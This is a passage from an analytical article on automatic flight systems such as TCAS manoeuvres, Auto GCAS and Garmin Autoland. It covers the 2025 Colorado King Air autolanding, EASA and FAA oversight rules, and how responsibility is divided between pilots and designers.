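On some newer aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre when it receives a TCAS instruction.

In the earlier example of an aircraft told to climb 35 seconds before the closest point, a pilot who reacted within five seconds gained about 710 feet, while an autopilot that reacted in one second would gain about 810. The extra 100 feet is useful, but the autopilot helps far more when the crew would not have responded at all, because it then adds the full 810 feet. The benefit of automatic flying therefore depends mainly on how many crews respond late, weakly or not at all, and the European radar recordings suggest that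 many do.

An automatic system can't resolve a dispute over who has priority. The crew of the Tupolev at Überlingen believed that the controller's instructions took priority over those from TCAS. If the aircraft had responded to TCAS automatically, they could still have disconnected the autopilot and descended.

TCAS can't wait until the last instant as Auto GCAS does, because the other aircraft, unlike a hill, is moving, and its own TCAS relies on the first aircraft to manoeuvre as instructed. TCAS therefore has to act earlier, when a collision is less certain, and some of its manoeuvres will turn out to be unnecessary. This is easier to accept for an airliner because most of the instructions are only to level off.

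The Air Force has developed a separate system that automatically avoids other aircraft. Weber reports that it can be combined with Auto GCAS. A combined system must not escape one hazard by flying into the other, for example by diving away from another aircraft towards a mountain.

### Landing when nobody answers

Garmin's Autoland takes over for much longer. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a single button, or it can start by itself. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for hours without anyone responding to controllers before crashing in South Dakota. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

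Autoland is, in effect, a diversion aid that acts on its own recommendation. Once it starts, it keeps the wings level and holds the aircraft's speed, or climbs if high ground is nearby, while it chooses an airport. The choice depends on factors such as runway length, wind and rain. Autoland then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

| | Auto GCAS | Automatic TCAS manoeuvre | Garmin Autoland |
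|---|---|---|---|
| Why the pilot might not act | Unaware or unconscious | Slow or doubtful | Incapacitated |
| How long the machine is in control | A few seconds | About half a minute | The rest of the flight |
| What the machine decides | When to pull up | How to climb or descend | Where to go, how to get there and how to land |

Autoland is justified in acting without consent because there may be nobody able to give it. When cabin pressure is dangerously low and the emergency descent has continued for long enough, the system treats the pilot as incapacitated. A lack of time can't be the justification, since Autoland flies for many minutes and could easily request consent.

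The system's certification rests on the same assumption. Airliners that land automatically in fog carry two or three sets of critical equipment, so that one failure doesn't cause a crash. Garmin persuaded regulators that an emergency system could meet a lower standard of reliability, because without it a flight whose pilots can no longer fly will probably end in disaster. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the airliner standard would have put the system out of reach for many of the smaller aircraft it was meant for.

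Autoland can be reliable enough to replace an unconscious pilot but not a healthy one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passengers left without a pilot would land safely on 500 flights in 10,000, and that Autoland would do so on 9,900, saving 9,400 flights. A fit crew might land safely on 9,999 of 10,000 flights. If they always let Autoland land instead, there would be 100 accidents instead of one. If they watched it and stepped in to prevent 95 per cent of those accidents, there would still be five.

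Garmin Autoland has hardly any record in real emergencies. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation outside testing by October 2026, and the pilots were conscious at the time.

### The King Air in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent system and Autoland then engaged automatically and took the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, where it landed safely.

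Early reports differed on how far this was the crew's choice. *King Air autolands in Colorado*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), says that the crew responded to the loss of pressure by allowing the system to take over. But the operator's fuller statement, quoted in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), says that the system engaged by itself when the cabin pressure fell too low. ABC News (2025) reports that the pilots then decided to leave it on. The two versions are compatible if "allowing" means that the crew didn't cancel the system after it had engaged without their consent.

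Other evidence supports parts of this account. Tracking data show the aircraft reaching 23,000 feet, turning north-east and descending to 18,000 feet. The tower's recording includes a synthetic voice reporting "pilot incapacitation" and announcing a landing in 19 minutes. Fire officials said nobody needed treatment, and a video shows two people leaving the aircraft on their own.

AOPA looked for the King Air crew's radio calls on the tower frequency, found none and could not explain why. Max Trescott, a pilot flying nearby, recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. According to AvBrief's *So Who's Really in Charge Here?*, Autoland had locked the radios to that frequency, as designed, and another pilot explained that the crew couldn't change it without cancelling the landing.

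So far, Buffalo River is the only source for the cause of the pressure loss and the crew's reasons for leaving Autoland on. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account, and the FAA was investigating. The company said that the crew left the system on because of "the complexity of the specific situation" and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

The flight also shows that an automated system can be wrong about a situation without causing an accident. Autoland correctly detected low cabin pressure but falsely announced that the pilots were incapacitated. Acting on that announcement, the controller cleared other aircraft out of the way and offered the King Air any runway. The airport closed after the landing, and controllers told other pilots to expect the closure to last at least 30 to 60 minutes. The disruption was modest for a false alarm, but a crew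 able to correct the announcement would have prevented some of it.

AvBrief describes pilots as about evenly divided between those who think the crew should have cancelled Autoland once their masks were on and those who consider it a tool for the crew to use as they saw fit. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. But the FAA told The Air Current that pilots may activate it when partially incapacitated, and a captain in an emergency may depart from the rules as far as the emergency requires.

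Leaving the system on for a few minutes seems reasonable. A lack of oxygen can impair pilots' judgement without their noticing, so a crew that has just lost cabin pressure has reason to doubt its fitness to fly. Once the pilots were sure they were thinking clearly and the aircraft was under control, the case for letting a less reliable system make the landing would have been much weaker. But we can't know when, or whether, this crew reached that point.

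Garmin designed Autoland to work if the crew could do nothing, and thought less about what conscious pilots would want. Conscious pilots had to either leave everything to Autoland or cancel it. A button that meant "pilot conscious, continue flying" could have stopped the false announcement and released the radios while Autoland kept control. Straub says Garmin is learning from the event.

### What the European rules would require

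EASA (2026) classifies AI systems into four levels by how work and authority are divided between person and machine. The right-hand column applies these levels to the storm example.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with the user | Cleans up weather data before anyone sees it |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Recommends the northern route |
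| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers round the storm while the crew supervise |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Continues to an airport with no pilot able to step in |

Level 2 covers both an aid that gives the crew 30 seconds to veto a turn and one that turns and then informs them, provided someone is overseeing it. The level alone therefore doesn't determine whether the pilot must consent. The level also depends on the state of the crew. If Autoland were classified this way, it would be at Level 3 with two unconscious pilots and at Level 2 with the two who watched it land in Colorado.

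Autoland probably falls outside these categories, as do TCAS and Auto GCAS. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises EASA's latest guidance, explains that the guidance covers systems that learn from data or draw their own inferences from a store of knowledge. It does not cover traditional software in which people write every rule by hand. The systems that now take control from pilots mostly belong to this older kind, so rules for AI would leave them under ordinary certification. (Auto GCAS is also a military system.)

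In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it says respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal will follow. The consultation has closed, but the specifications are still a proposal.

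In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that also covers Level 3, which EASA (2026) says opens the way to operations where the human user is remote or not present at all. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August. A concept paper is not binding, but aircraft makers use it to see what future rules may require.

According to the blog's summary, the draft describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system takes the place of a human monitor.

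A remote supervisor needs the alert early enough to understand the situation, as does a crew taking back a delegated task. A second machine can react faster than a remote supervisor, but it needs its own source of data to catch the first machine's mistakes.

The draft would also lower the required level of assurance by one step for AI that makes flying safer overall, except where a failure would be most catastrophic. Garmin made a similar argument for Autoland, and the flight in Colorado shows its weakness. The safety benefit depends on who uses the system and when. If healthy crews start using a system that regulators approved for unconscious ones, the benefit that justified the lower standard shrinks.

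### The US position

In the United States, the FAA certified Autoland under its existing framework as an emergency system with a stated purpose. The agency told The Air Current that it accepts such systems if they work as intended and comply with safety regulations. The pilot-in-command rule still applies.

Companies that want automation for everyday flying face a higher standard. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan that would handle a whole flight, including taxiing and landing. Because pilots would use it routinely, the company says it is designing the system to meet or exceed the safety requirements for small aircraft and the existing standards for automatic landing. If the pilot later works from the ground, the company expects them to remain the pilot in command.

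The European and US approaches ask for different things:

| | Override | Monitoring | Human factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| European proposal of November 2025 (Levels 1 and 2) | A person oversees Level 2 systems and has a workable way to override them | The operator looks for declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour | The person needs suitable training and alerts, and a realistic role |
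| European draft of June 2026 (adds Level 3) | A remote person or an independent system can step in | The same, with oversight built into the operation | The alert has to give a remote person enough to act on |
| FAA on Autoland | The pilot can cancel it | The FAA reviews information from service and may change training or procedures | The flight manual limits its use; it is unclear whether any operator has formal training for it |

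The European entries for override, monitoring and human factors draw on the themes and questions that EASA sets out for regulators, so the final rules may be narrower or more detailed. EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells regulators to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A regulator could answer this by timing pilots in a simulator. If pilots take six seconds to recognise a bad manoeuvre and the manoeuvre becomes irreversible after four, the override shouldn't count as a safeguard.

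The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI any operational authority, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. If that principle applied to all automation, it would rule out Auto GCAS, which needs authority for a few seconds to save an aircraft. The principle is easier to defend for a planning aid, because a crew choosing between two airports usually has time to decide.

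### Who answers when the pilot could not intervene?

Both approaches leave responsibility partly unresolved. In its list for regulators, EASA asks who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but doesn't answer. US rules make the pilot in command responsible, which is hard to defend when the pilot had two seconds to act.

Organisations can be accountable but software can't, as Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current. So if a pilot could not have prevented an accident, other people or the organisations behind the system must be accountable for it.

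How much time the pilot had to act is a good guide to who should be held responsible. Suppose Auto GCAS pulls up because of an error in its terrain database, and the aircraft hits another in the formation one second later. The pilot had no time to prevent the collision. Responsibility reasonably falls on the people who built the database, chose when the system would act and approved it for service. The pilot would share the blame only for something done earlier, such as ignoring a known fault before take-off.

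Suppose an aid turns an airliner towards the wrong airport and the crew have ten minutes to notice. It is fair to hold them accountable for failing to turn back, provided the display showed where the aircraft was going. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics says his company asks what information and capability a person must have before anyone can hold them accountable. If designers have to answer that question for each automatic action, they will find some for which no pilot could have enough information or capability.

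The Colorado flight falls between these cases. The crew had many minutes to cancel Autoland, so staying with it was their decision. But they may not have known that Autoland can't break off a landing and go around, because the supplement to the aircraft's flight manual doesn't mention this. If a vehicle had driven onto the runway in the last few seconds, the pilots would have had to realise that the aircraft was going to land regardless, disconnect the system and climb away by hand.

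According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for a crash, whether or not they had the information needed to supervise the system. Some of that blame would have been fair, since they chose to use the system for something other than the main purpose it was certified for. But the manufacturer and the FAA would have had to explain why the manual didn't mention the missing go-around, and the operator what it had taught its pilots to do if Autoland started while they were still conscious.
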